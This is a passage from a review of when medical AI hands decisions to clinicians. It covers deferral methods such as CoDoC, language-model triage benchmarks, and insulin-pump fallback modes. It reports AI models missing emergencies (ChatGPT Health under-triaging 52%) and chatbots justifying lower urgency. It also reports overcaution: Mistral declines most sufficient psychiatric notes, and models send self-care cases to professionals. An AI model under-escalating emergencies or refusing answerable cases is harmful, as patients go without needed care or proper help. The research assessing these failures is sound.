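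CoDoC uses these records to estimate whether the model or the clinician does better at each score. Typically, the model decides when the score is very low or very high, and the clinician decides in between. The developer chooses how much weight to give sensitivity and specificity. The method also smooths its estimates, because a hospital may have few confirmed cancers to learn from (one US dataset had 26).

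The rejector receives only the score for a new patient. If two women have the same score, CoDoC makes the same choice for both, even if a radiologist would find one mammogram easy and the other very hard. CoDoC still uses a confidence threshold, but the threshold reflects how clinicians have done at each level of confidence.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested CoDoC mainly on mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC either accepted the AI's result or used the result of this whole process.

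| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Compared with the two readers, the setting that favoured specificity would have produced about 200 fewer false alarms and found about three more cancers. It would also have reduced human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The published headline figure is a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

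The setting that favoured sensitivity would have found 14 more cancers but raised about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues call its specificity non-inferior to that of the two readers, but their margin was five percentage points, and a loss that large would have meant almost 1,300 extra false alarms in this group. A test of non-inferiority can't settle whether about 18 more false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found, so the screening programme has to decide.

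On US mammograms that a single radiologist had read, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and more than halved the number of human readings. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. This test set seems to have included only about 30 cancers, so 96.7% would be 29 out of 30, and one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by over three points.

The method does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records from Bangladesh. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not significantly improve it for the two most accurate. The researchers then trained the rejector on the test data itself and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores in which it could hand over the decision. Even with this unfair advantage, it hardly improved on those two systems. Apparently,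 radiologists were not especially likely to be right at the scores where the AI tended to be wrong. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before it pays for a rejector.

A team gains most when its members are good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* follows CoDoC's approach for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. The paper reports that choosing between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

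All of CoDoC's results come from past readings, and no clinician received a case from it. Where the rule would have handed a case over, the researchers used what the clinicians had decided at the time. This assumes that the clinicians would have made the same decisions if they had seen only the cases CoDoC passed on.

This assumption is doubtful because rejectors change the mix of cases the clinician sees. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of rejector on chest X-rays in which a collapsed lung was rare. When the rejectors handed over about 10% of all films, they handed over between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. It makes sense to send difficult, rare cases to a human, but the human then sees an unusual mix. In a separate experiment with galaxy photographs, Pesenti and colleagues found that lay participants were less accurate when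 the mix was very lopsided.

### A clinician guided by AI

So far, the choice has been between the device and an unaided clinician. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, in which the clinician decides after seeing the AI's suggestion. The suggestion can help the clinician in some cases but mislead them in others, so the rejector also determines when to show it.

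The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The system had to decide whether each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, was present. Radiologists alone were right 91.9% of the time, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. The best rejector with all three options reached 97.5% and handed 38.2% of the decisions to humans. Ordinary learning to defer, without the guided option, reached only 92.0%.

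The gain of five points is large, but it is weak evidence that a device can recognise a difficult case. The best type of rejector did just as well when it was given only the name of the finding and no information about the patient's X-ray. Such a rejector is a fixed list, which might assign every question about fractures to a guided radiologist and every question about some other finding to the AI. If it hands over 38% of the decisions, the radiologist gets about five of the 14 findings on every film. The radiologist would then have to open every film, and the saving in work would be much smaller than 62%.

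Sun and colleagues also pooled readings from several people to represent the "radiologist" in this study. Up to ten radiologists had read the films, but in varying combinations, and there were too few readings to train a rejector for each person. A pooled opinion is usually more accurate than one person's, so a hospital with one radiologist on duty might see different results.

The three-option system also did better than ordinary learning to defer on two larger collections of chest X-rays, scoring 98.8% against 95.0% on one and 96.9% against 95.3% on the other. But neither collection included readings made with AI assistance, so the researchers simulated them by changing some correct answers to wrong ones, at a rate that depended on the finding. A rejector that bases its choice on the finding is well suited to data made this way.

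### Records of clinicians' decisions

Estimating h requires records of what clinicians decided and what turned out to be true. UK breast screening has both, because the programme stores each reader's opinion, and later biopsies show who had cancer. Many clinics have only the final report and no follow-up for patients they sent home.

Even good records may contain too few cases to estimate a clinician's error rate precisely. Suppose a radiologist made three errors in 100 recorded cases. Her true error rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 8.5%. With r/C at 5%, the right threshold for handing cases to her could be between about 6% and 13.5%. Separate estimates for each disease or type of image would be even less certain.

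Pooling clinicians' decisions gives more data but hides the differences between clinicians. This may be acceptable if they tend to make similar mistakes. In the English mammography data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader whose decisions it had not trained on, with an average gain of 5.4 points in sensitivity. Mozannar and Sontag dealt with missing records differently. They trained a model on the cases an expert had labelled, used it to predict where the expert would go wrong on the rest, and then trained the rejector on both.

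Once a device is in use, a clinician's review can reveal its mistakes on the cases it hands over, but nobody checks the cases it keeps. If the first few reviews at some level of confidence happen to find no errors, a system that learns from reviews may stop handing over such cases and never get the evidence that would correct it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, deal with this by assuming the lowest accuracy compatible with the reviews so far. The system therefore hands over more cases at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. Their method treats the expert's answer as correct, which is reasonable for exam questions but less so for mammograms.

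### Clinicians whose accuracy changes

Most methods also assume that a clinician's accuracy stays the same. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops. Specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 28%. A rejector trained on the average of the two would hand over too few cases early on and too many later.

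Mou and colleagues give the rejector information about time. One version learns a separate rule for each point in the working day. Another also uses the clinician's recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy followed a pattern from a study of tired trainee radiologists. Ordinary learning to defer had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.792, compared with 0.837 for the first version and 0.836 for the second. When the simulated radiologist's accuracy followed a pattern from emergency departments instead, the averages were 0.774, 0.807 and 0.806, respectively.

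These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare. They did not test any real clinicians, but they did replay the answers of three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the tests with simulated labellers of photographs, knowing the time of day was more useful than knowing how well the person had just done. Withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but the device gets feedback only from cases it hands over. If it has almost stopped handing cases to a tired doctor, it is unlikely to detect that she has recovered.

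A rejector of this kind gives the device more cases when the clinician is tired, which reduces human oversight. Mou and colleagues want clinicians to be able to override the rejector, and warn that employers could use records of a clinician's accuracy to monitor her. The cost rule compares the device only with the clinician on duty, but if a case can wait until morning or go to a colleague, that may be better than having either of them decide.

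### Fifty reviews for 1,000 cases

The methods above work only if someone is free to review the cases. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a theoretical paper about choosing among several experts, does not cover limits on their availability. In a hospital, those limits may determine where the threshold is set.

Suppose a device receives 1,000 cases a day and the clinicians can review 50. As before, a review counts as a loss of 1, an error counts as a loss of 20, and the clinicians get 3% of cases wrong, so the device should hand over any case it has more than an 8% chance of getting wrong.

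| Cases per day | Device's chance of error | Should a human review them? | Does a human review them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 70 | 12% | Yes | No |
| 880 | 1% | No | No |

The rule calls for 120 reviews, but the clinicians have time for only the 50 riskiest cases, so the working threshold is now between 12% and 25%. The device gets 8.4 of the other 70 cases wrong on average, whereas the clinicians would have got 2.1 wrong. The shortage of reviewers therefore causes about six extra errors a day. If a faulty scanner one day produced 200 cases with a 25% chance of error, the clinicians would still review only 50, and the device would decide most of the 200 itself.

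When time is short, clinicians should start with the cases where p − h is largest, which are not always the riskiest ones. Suppose the 20 cases at the top of the table are so hard that the clinicians would get 35% of them wrong. Reviewing all 20 would prevent one error on average, while spending the same time on 20 of the cases with a 12% risk would prevent 1.8. Choosing cases this way requires a separate estimate of h for each kind of case.

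A fixed daily limit also ignores waiting time. Saketos and colleagues let the threshold depend on how many cases are already in the queue. Suppose each waiting case adds a penalty of 0.1 points per time slot, the clinicians finish one case per slot and nine are waiting. A tenth case adds one point for waiting, which doubles the total penalty for a review from 1 point to 2. The threshold then rises from 8% to 13%, or higher if more cases are on their way, because the new case delays them too. In tests with language models answering medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts couldn't keep up, and none when they finished each case before the next arrived.

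In Saketos and colleagues' model, the queue has a maximum length, and when it is full the system gives the language model's answer, however uncertain that answer is. A medical device shouldn't do that with a patient who has a danger sign, so a hospital would need to keep some review slots free for these patients. For less urgent cases, the device could give no result and tell staff to refer the patient elsewhere, as IDx-DR does when the photographs are poor.

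## Do language models recognise when to ask, decide or hand over?

A patient talking to a chatbot supplies evidence one message at a time, whereas the software behind a retinal camera receives all its photographs at once. Someone who types "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" may have skipped lunch or may be having a stroke, and the model needs more information to distinguish the two. After each message, it must choose whether to give advice, ask a question or hand the case over, because the patient may not mention a danger sign until the end.

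In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) put that question to ChatGPT-5.5. It told the user to sit down and eat something, listed many reasons to call an ambulance, and only then asked about chest tightness and slurred speech. The reply contained all the right medical content, but a dizzy person would have had to work out which part applied to her.

A public chatbot usually has no clinician to hand a decision to. The closest it comes to runtime escalation is telling the user to see one, and the user must then act on that advice. The studies in this section tested general-purpose models, research prototypes and ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. None presents its system as an authorised medical device. A manufacturer could build a device on the same models and add its own rules for handing decisions to a clinician.

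### Asking for missing information

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models at 269 points in patients' accounts of their symptoms. At each point the model received everything the patient had disclosed so far, and GPT-5.5 classified its reply as a request for information, self-care advice, a non-urgent referral or an urgent one. At 74 of the points, the right action was to ask for information. The models did so 19% of the time when given only the patient's words, and 33.5% of the time when also instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. With that instruction, they recommended a non-urgent appointment without asking 41.5% of the time.

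The models were more accurate once the patient had given all the details. In the public half of the test, models given the instruction averaged 58.4% accuracy over all points and 73.9% at the last one. They chose correctly at every point in only 34.9% of cases. A test that starts with the complete case would miss many of these errors.

The cases were less messy than those of real patients. GPT-5.5 rebuilt them from existing consultations and medical questions. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases it flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

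Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a benchmark called Safe-Psych from 1,048 real notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English and divided into sections. Two psychiatrists marked the earliest section at which the evidence supported a diagnosis, and a third settled disagreements about whether it ever did. Nine models then read the sections in order. When the psychiatrists thought it was too early to diagnose at the first section, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. Nobody had told the models they could ask. Diagnoses the models made too early were less accurate than those they made on time.

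*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, the last with its reasoning mode off. The study used 50 synthetic cases and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each, which gave 200 situations, without telling them how much remained hidden. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item of evidence, or defer to a clinician.

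The three models did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the evidence was visible, Gemini diagnosed 92% of the cases, while Qwen still asked for more evidence in half of them.

In 105 situations where Qwen asked for information and an answer existed, Yang and Wu compared the effect of giving it the item it asked for with that of giving it a random item. Qwen made a diagnosis in 67.6% of situations after receiving the item it asked for and in 57.1% after receiving the random one. It diagnosed correctly in 43.8% of all situations with its chosen item and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About two-thirds of the diagnoses it made were correct in both cases. Qwen's questions may have made it more likely to diagnose without making its diagnoses more reliable, though the increase in diagnoses was itself on the edge of statistical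 significance.

The cases are labelled with a correct diagnosis but not a correct action, so the study can show that the models disagree about when to defer, but not which of them was right.

### New information that changes the answer

*Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 scenarios, such as a request to refill a thyroid prescription, with ten versions of each, for a total of 400 episodes. Some versions are complete, while others leave out a necessary fact, add an outdated summary, introduce a contradiction, or reveal a danger sign after the request. In the thyroid case, the agent should refill the prescription if the record is complete, ask if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss after making the request.

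The researchers tested five small open-weight models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters. They gave the models a checklist of things to look for and told them that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one. The table gives the share of episodes in which each model chose an acceptable action, and the share of required escalations it missed.

| Model | Complete | Missing fact | Outdated summary | Contradiction | Late danger sign | Escalations missed |
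|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% | 48% |

Accuracy on complete cases was a poor guide to performance on the others. Qwen3-1.7B answered almost everything, so it looked nearly as good as the largest model until something in the case changed. When Llama should have escalated, it asked a question 70% of the time and escalated 10% of the time. The models often identified the danger correctly in their explanations. Gemma, for example, identified the thyroid symptoms but still asked for clarification.

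These figures measure agreement with one author's view of the right action, which no clinician checked. Of the 100 required escalations in the test, 20 also had an acceptable alternative, so some of the misses are harmless even by the author's standard. Zheng and colleagues did not test any frontier models.

The researchers also tried an outside check, which searched the text for phrases that suggest danger, contradiction or missing information and could override the model. It cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but needless ones rose to between 7% and 17%. The check caught all 30 of the original phrases but none when the researchers reworded them, for example by replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea". It also raised an alarm over "pharmacy, lot number", because those words contain "arm" followed by "numb".

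In a conversation, even a danger-sign rule depends on recognising the danger sign in the patient's own words. A form with a box for sudden loss of vision avoids this problem, but every patient then has to answer the question.

### Sending emergencies to care

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and for patients whose breathing was about to fail. According to Hua and colleagues, it also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

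When family or friends played down the patient's symptoms, the tool's recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. Its crisis messages for suicidal thoughts appeared more often when the patient described no specific method than when they described one.

A test of psychiatric emergencies found a much lower miss rate. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In their explanations, they often acknowledged that the patient was deteriorating badly, but justified the lower urgency on the grounds that the patient wasn't suicidal or violent.

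Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. For patients who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only 19.6% of the time. A clinic that followed this advice would catch most emergencies but see many people sooner than necessary.

The 52% and the 5.5% don't show that chatbots are better at psychiatry, because Weilnhammer and colleagues told the models that the task was psychiatric triage and defined the four levels of urgency. The messages also contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words. Few people in a crisis would write such a full account, and Hua and colleagues' results suggest that the models would often fail to ask for what was missing.

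The right level for each case is also somewhat uncertain. GPT-5.4 wrote the psychiatric cases, and a psychiatrist checked them. When 50 clinicians rated them independently, pairs rating the same case agreed 63% of the time. The chatbots' miss rate was 8.1% on the cases that at least three-quarters of the raters called emergencies.

Results for other conditions fall between these two. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure is based on 50 responses, so ChatGPT's true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

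Hua and colleagues' test included 51 points at which the patient needed urgent care. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed five of these and recommended urgent care at 36 of the other 218 points. At 123 points the right response was either self-care or more questions, but the model recommended seeing a professional at 70 of them.

### Permission to abstain

Presacan and colleagues gave models the complete psychiatric notes and told them that they could decline and should diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. Most still diagnosed over 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists had judged insufficient, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B declined more often, but it also declined nearly 60% of the cases with enough evidence.

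In 1,000 such notes, about 90 would be insufficient. A model with Mistral's habits would needlessly decline around 540 of the other 910.

The instruction changes how often the model answers, but it doesn't help the model tell a sufficient note from an insufficient one. If the model can't distinguish them well, more caution makes it decline more of both. The same happens when a developer moves the threshold on a poor confidence score. Models that were better at diagnosis also had this problem. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash more time to reason improved its diagnoses, but it still declined many cases it should have diagnosed.

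Safe-Psych has a better reference standard than most of these tests because psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis. They judged only 9% insufficient, so the rates for those cases are less certain. They also didn't judge whether a psychiatrist should take over the case, which may be necessary even when the diagnosis is clear.

The same instruction can shift different models' errors in opposite directions. In Hua and colleagues' test, asking GPT-5.5 to be brief, safe and action-oriented reduced its missed urgent cases from eight to five of 51 but raised its unnecessary recommendations to see a professional from 43% to 57%. The same request reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary recommendations from 62% to 35% but raised its missed urgent cases from eight to 12. Haiku had the best overall score with the instruction, so a developer who looked only at that score wouldn't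 have noticed the extra missed cases.

Zheng and colleagues' safety checklist had a similar effect on Gemma-3-4B. The model made 52% of the required escalations with the checklist, down from 64% without it, because it sometimes asked a question instead of escalating. This was more cautious in a sense, but a patient with a danger sign needed the escalation.

Adding a separate option to ask did not solve this for Qwen 3.8 27B. When Yang and Wu allowed it only to diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones in the 200 situations. When it could also ask or defer, it made 78 correct diagnoses and 30 wrong ones. At least 12 of those 30 errors were in situations where it had previously been right or had abstained. When all the evidence was visible, its error rate fell by 14 percentage points, but in half of those cases it asked for information that didn't exist and never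 reached a decision.

### Committing too early or too late

Emergency crews need a suggestion early enough to use it. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to follow a conversation between a crew and a patient. After every two utterances, the model either names a diagnosis or waits. The paper calls waiting "defer", but the model hands over no decision because the crew is in charge throughout.

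Nobody had labelled when each diagnosis became justified, so the researchers estimated it. They asked a diagnostic model for eight answers at each point in a conversation, and looked for the earliest point, after the opening exchanges, from which at least six of the eight answers were right at every step. They trained the new model to wait before that point and to name the diagnosis after it.

Further training then rewarded the model for being early, accurate and consistent. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct first diagnosis, −4.5 for a wrong one and −1.5 for never giving one. If q is the chance of being right, giving a diagnosis scores better on average than giving none when q − 4.5(1 − q) is greater than −1.5, or when q is above about 55%. The other rewards shift this threshold, but it shows how much the model's caution depends on penalties the researchers chose. A device that acted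 without a crew would need much heavier penalties for errors.

Ge and colleagues tested the model on transcripts of 60 simulated emergencies. Its first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 82.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 75.0% for GPT-6 Sol. These two were the newest frontier models in any of the tests described here, and both ran with their reasoning modes off.

The researchers also checked whether the models waited when they should have. At each point they forced the model to name a diagnosis and noted whether it was wrong. When it was wrong, DoC had chosen to wait only 34.7% of the time, Claude Opus 5 32.5% and GPT-6 Sol 22.9%, so all three usually committed to a diagnosis even when their best guess was wrong. Their decisions to wait were more reliable, since the forced diagnosis was wrong in 83% of DoC's waits, 68% of Claude's and 78% of GPT's.

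One clinician, a certified emergency medical technician, reviewed DoC's output for all 60 simulations with the correct answers visible, and rated it helpful in 35, neutral in five and harmful in 20. The main complaint was a wrong diagnosis in 11 cases and timing in six, with some outputs too early and others too late. In one case, the model diagnosed heat stroke as soon as a patient described burning up and shivering. The diagnosis was correct, but the clinician rated the output harmful because an infection could have caused the same symptoms and the model gave its answer before there was any information on whether the patient had been outside, or for how long. In another, the model diagnosed a stroke only after a crew member had suggested one, which was too late to help.

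In four more cases, the clinician complained that the model never committed to an answer. One of these patients had a low blood sugar of 52, and the crew was already giving him glucose. Ge and colleagues intend their models for research and have not validated them for clinical use.

### Stated confidence and other signals

A hospital could ignore a model's choice of action and hand the decision to a clinician whenever some measure of the model's uncertainty passes a set threshold. The simplest measure is the confidence the model reports when asked.

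Stated confidence was a poor guide to when to escalate in these tests. In the psychiatric triage study, the chatbots called their confidence high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so a rule that escalated every answer with less than high confidence would have caught none of them. Zheng and colleagues' small models reported average confidence between 83% and 95%, with little difference between right and wrong decisions. The researchers tried to tune an escalation rule that used only stated confidence, but the best rule they found never changed what the model did.

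Even an accurate confidence figure may not show whether a clinician should take over. A model can be 95% sure of the correct thyroid dose while the patient's palpitations mean that a clinician should see her today. Another model may be unsure which of two mild viral infections a patient has, but both call for rest, so nobody needs to take over. Confidence in an answer is relevant only to p, which is one of the quantities in the cost rule.

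Developers can also read probabilities directly from a language model, but these are probabilities of pieces of text, so the model splits its probability for a single diagnosis between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) adapted a small medical imaging model to score a fixed list of possible answers and compared it with a version that wrote its answer as text. The scoring version had up to ten times less calibration error, with similar accuracy on most tasks. The study could not separate the effect of the new format from that of the extra training that went with it, and it did not test handing decisions to a clinician.

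Repeating the whole consultation and checking whether the answers agree works better, but takes several times as much computing. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that needs less computing. Their model, Qwen3.5-4B, is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. It takes a history, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The same model then receives only the evidence it collected, without its reasoning or diagnosis, and rates on a five-level scale whether that evidence is enough to support a diagnosis.

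The researchers read the model's probability for each of the five levels, correct for the levels it favours when given no evidence, and average the result into a score between 0 and 1. Hiding the diagnosis matters because a plausible explanation could lead the model to overrate the evidence.

On 551 cases covering seven common acute conditions, the model diagnosed 84% correctly. Qiu and colleagues then used each signal to choose half of the cases for the system to keep. With text probabilities, about 28 of the kept diagnoses were wrong. With agreement across five consultations, three were wrong, and the sufficiency score did equally well after a single consultation. Stated confidence was hard to use because over 60% of the cases scored either 1.0 or 0.95, and a threshold couldn't separate tied cases.

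The sufficiency score did not do as well everywhere.

| Cases | Correct, all cases | Correct, half with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| Mixed specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, without radiologists' conclusions | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| Liver cancer, without imaging | 79.0% | 84.6% |

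A model can misread the evidence even when it is sufficient. In one of the mixed-specialty cases, the system ran the consultation five times and found a positive test for tuberculosis in the patient's spinal fluid in three of them. It still gave three different wrong diagnoses. Larger models did better on these cases, reaching 81% and 86% accuracy in the half with the highest scores, but they still got at least one in eight of the kept cases wrong. The good result for the full liver records is also less impressive than it looks, because a simple search for cancer terms in the imaging reports was equally accurate over the whole group.

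Repeating the consultation helped when the model's answers varied from one run to the next. For abdominal pain, using agreement across five consultations raised accuracy in the retained half of cases from 96.7% to 99.0%. Repetition couldn't correct the errors in liver cases with missing information, where the model often made the same mistake each time.

A system that keeps the top half of cases does so however weak the evidence is. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a test before the system goes into use. A hospital runs the system on up to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses and checks the half it would keep. The system passes only if its accuracy on that half is very likely to be at least 95%, allowing for chance. With 150 kept cases, it can make at most three errors. If the system fails with one consultation per patient, the hospital tries five, and if that fails too, clinicians review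 every case.

The researchers simulated this procedure 200 times for each group, dividing the cases at random each time. For the seven acute conditions, a single consultation passed in 98% of simulations. Abdominal pain needed the five-consultation test in 82.5%. The mixed specialties never passed, even with the target lowered to 90%, so clinicians would have reviewed every case. The liver records passed in only 28% of simulations despite 98.9% accuracy, because the group was too small to rule out chance.

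The test applies to the hospital's mix of patients at the time of testing. When the researchers added more patients with a rarer liver cancer, accuracy in the kept half fell from 98.9% to 88.3%, so a hospital whose mix changed in this way would need to test the system again.

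## How do devices that deliver treatment return control?

A diagnostic device can withhold its answer and leave the diagnosis to a clinician, but a device that delivers treatment can't just stop, because the patient still needs a dose. If an insulin pump shuts down, the patient's blood sugar rises, and if it keeps delivering insulin at the wrong rate, her blood sugar may fall far enough to make her unconscious. The manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance what the device will do between the end of automatic control and the moment a person takes over.

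The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers non-binding advice on this problem. A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body, compares it with a target and adjusts the treatment by itself. Examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen and pumps that adjust a blood-pressure drug. Many of these devices don't use machine learning. Their algorithms may use equations for how the body responds to a drug, or a decision table taken from clinical guidelines.

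### Fallback mode

IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for closed-loop controllers, defines fallback mode as the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops controlling treatment automatically. The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow this standard.

A pump in intensive care might automatically adjust a drug to keep a patient's blood pressure up. If the pressure sensor comes loose, the pump can no longer measure the drug's effect. In the FDA's example of a disconnected sensor, the device switches to "open-loop" delivery, in which it keeps giving the drug at a preset rate, and alerts the user, who here would be a nurse or doctor. The screen should show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received, the patient's recent vital signs and how to fix the fault. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the nurse to enter any treatment given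 in the meantime, so that its limits on the total dose still hold.

The guidance tells manufacturers to consider the nurse's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and then to verify that users can do what the device expects of them. It doesn't set a specific response time. In effect, the total time needed to detect the fault, reach the patient, understand the screen and get a new dose working must be shorter than the time the patient can safely spend in fallback mode.

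Suppose the preset rate will keep this patient safe for six minutes. The pump takes one minute to rule out a brief glitch, the nurse takes three more minutes to arrive and one to read the screen, and her new dose takes two minutes to work. The total is seven minutes, so the patient is at risk for the last one. The manufacturer could make the pump report faults sooner, but it would then raise more false alarms. A better preset rate might keep the patient safe for longer without adding false alarms.

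A device can delay a handover by compensating so well that nobody notices the patient getting worse. If a patient is bleeding internally, a pump that controls her blood pressure gives more and more of the drug. Her pressure stays normal, so the monitor's alarm doesn't sound. By the time the pump reaches its maximum rate and the nurse takes over, the patient is much sicker than the nurse remembers. The FDA therefore recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary, and warning the user when a device has run at its limit for longer than expected. It also lists users' loss of attention and skill among the hazards of automation.

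### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery has the longest record of closed-loop control in everyday life. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a pump adjusts the background supply of insulin. The FDA approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in September 2016. Its users still had to enter their meals, which is why such systems are called hybrid. The algorithm came from conventional control engineering and responded to how far glucose was from the target, how long it had been off target, and how fast it was changing.

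The 670G left automatic mode, which Medtronic called Auto Mode, if it lost the sensor's signal, if the user didn't calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test, or if glucose stayed too high for too long. It also did so after delivering insulin at its maximum rate for four hours or its minimum for two and a half, since either could mean that the sensor was wrong or that insulin wasn't reaching the body. In many of these situations, the pump first delivered insulin at a cautious fixed rate for up to 90 minutes and prompted the user for a finger-prick reading. If the problem continued, it returned to manual mode and the background rates programmed before automation took over.

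Control went back to the patient or, for a child, usually to a parent. No clinician was on call. The handover could happen at school or at three in the morning, and whoever took over had to find out what was wrong and decide what to do.

Many people got tired of this. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started on the 670G. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 33% had by 12 months. Of the 26 people who had stopped by 12 months, 16 cited sensor problems as the reason. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget and colleagues, 2020) studied 92 young people, whose time in Auto Mode fell from 66% in the first month to 51% in the sixth.

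These figures measure how much people used automatic control, not how often the pump gave it back, since users could also switch it off themselves. Still, frequent calibration requests and exits from automatic control seem to have led some people to stop using it, and they then lost its benefit even when it would have worked. In Lal and colleagues' study, people who spent more time in Auto Mode had better long-term glucose control, although people who manage their diabetes well may also find it easier to stay in Auto Mode.

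Medtronic's later MiniMed 780G could run at its insulin limits for longer before leaving automatic mode, and it automatically gave extra insulin when glucose was high. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed 780G System* (Da Silva et al., 2022) found that 4,120 users spent 94% of their time in automatic mode. The comparison with the 670G is rough because the two groups of users differed, but the gap is large. Some of the 670G's exits were probably needless escalations. However, allowing more time at the limits means that a pump with a blocked tube may run for longer before anyone is alerted.

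### UpDoc

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. It tells patients how much to take, and they inject it themselves. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025, and the company announced the clearance the following June. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company describes it as the first cleared software of its kind to use language models that talk to patients.

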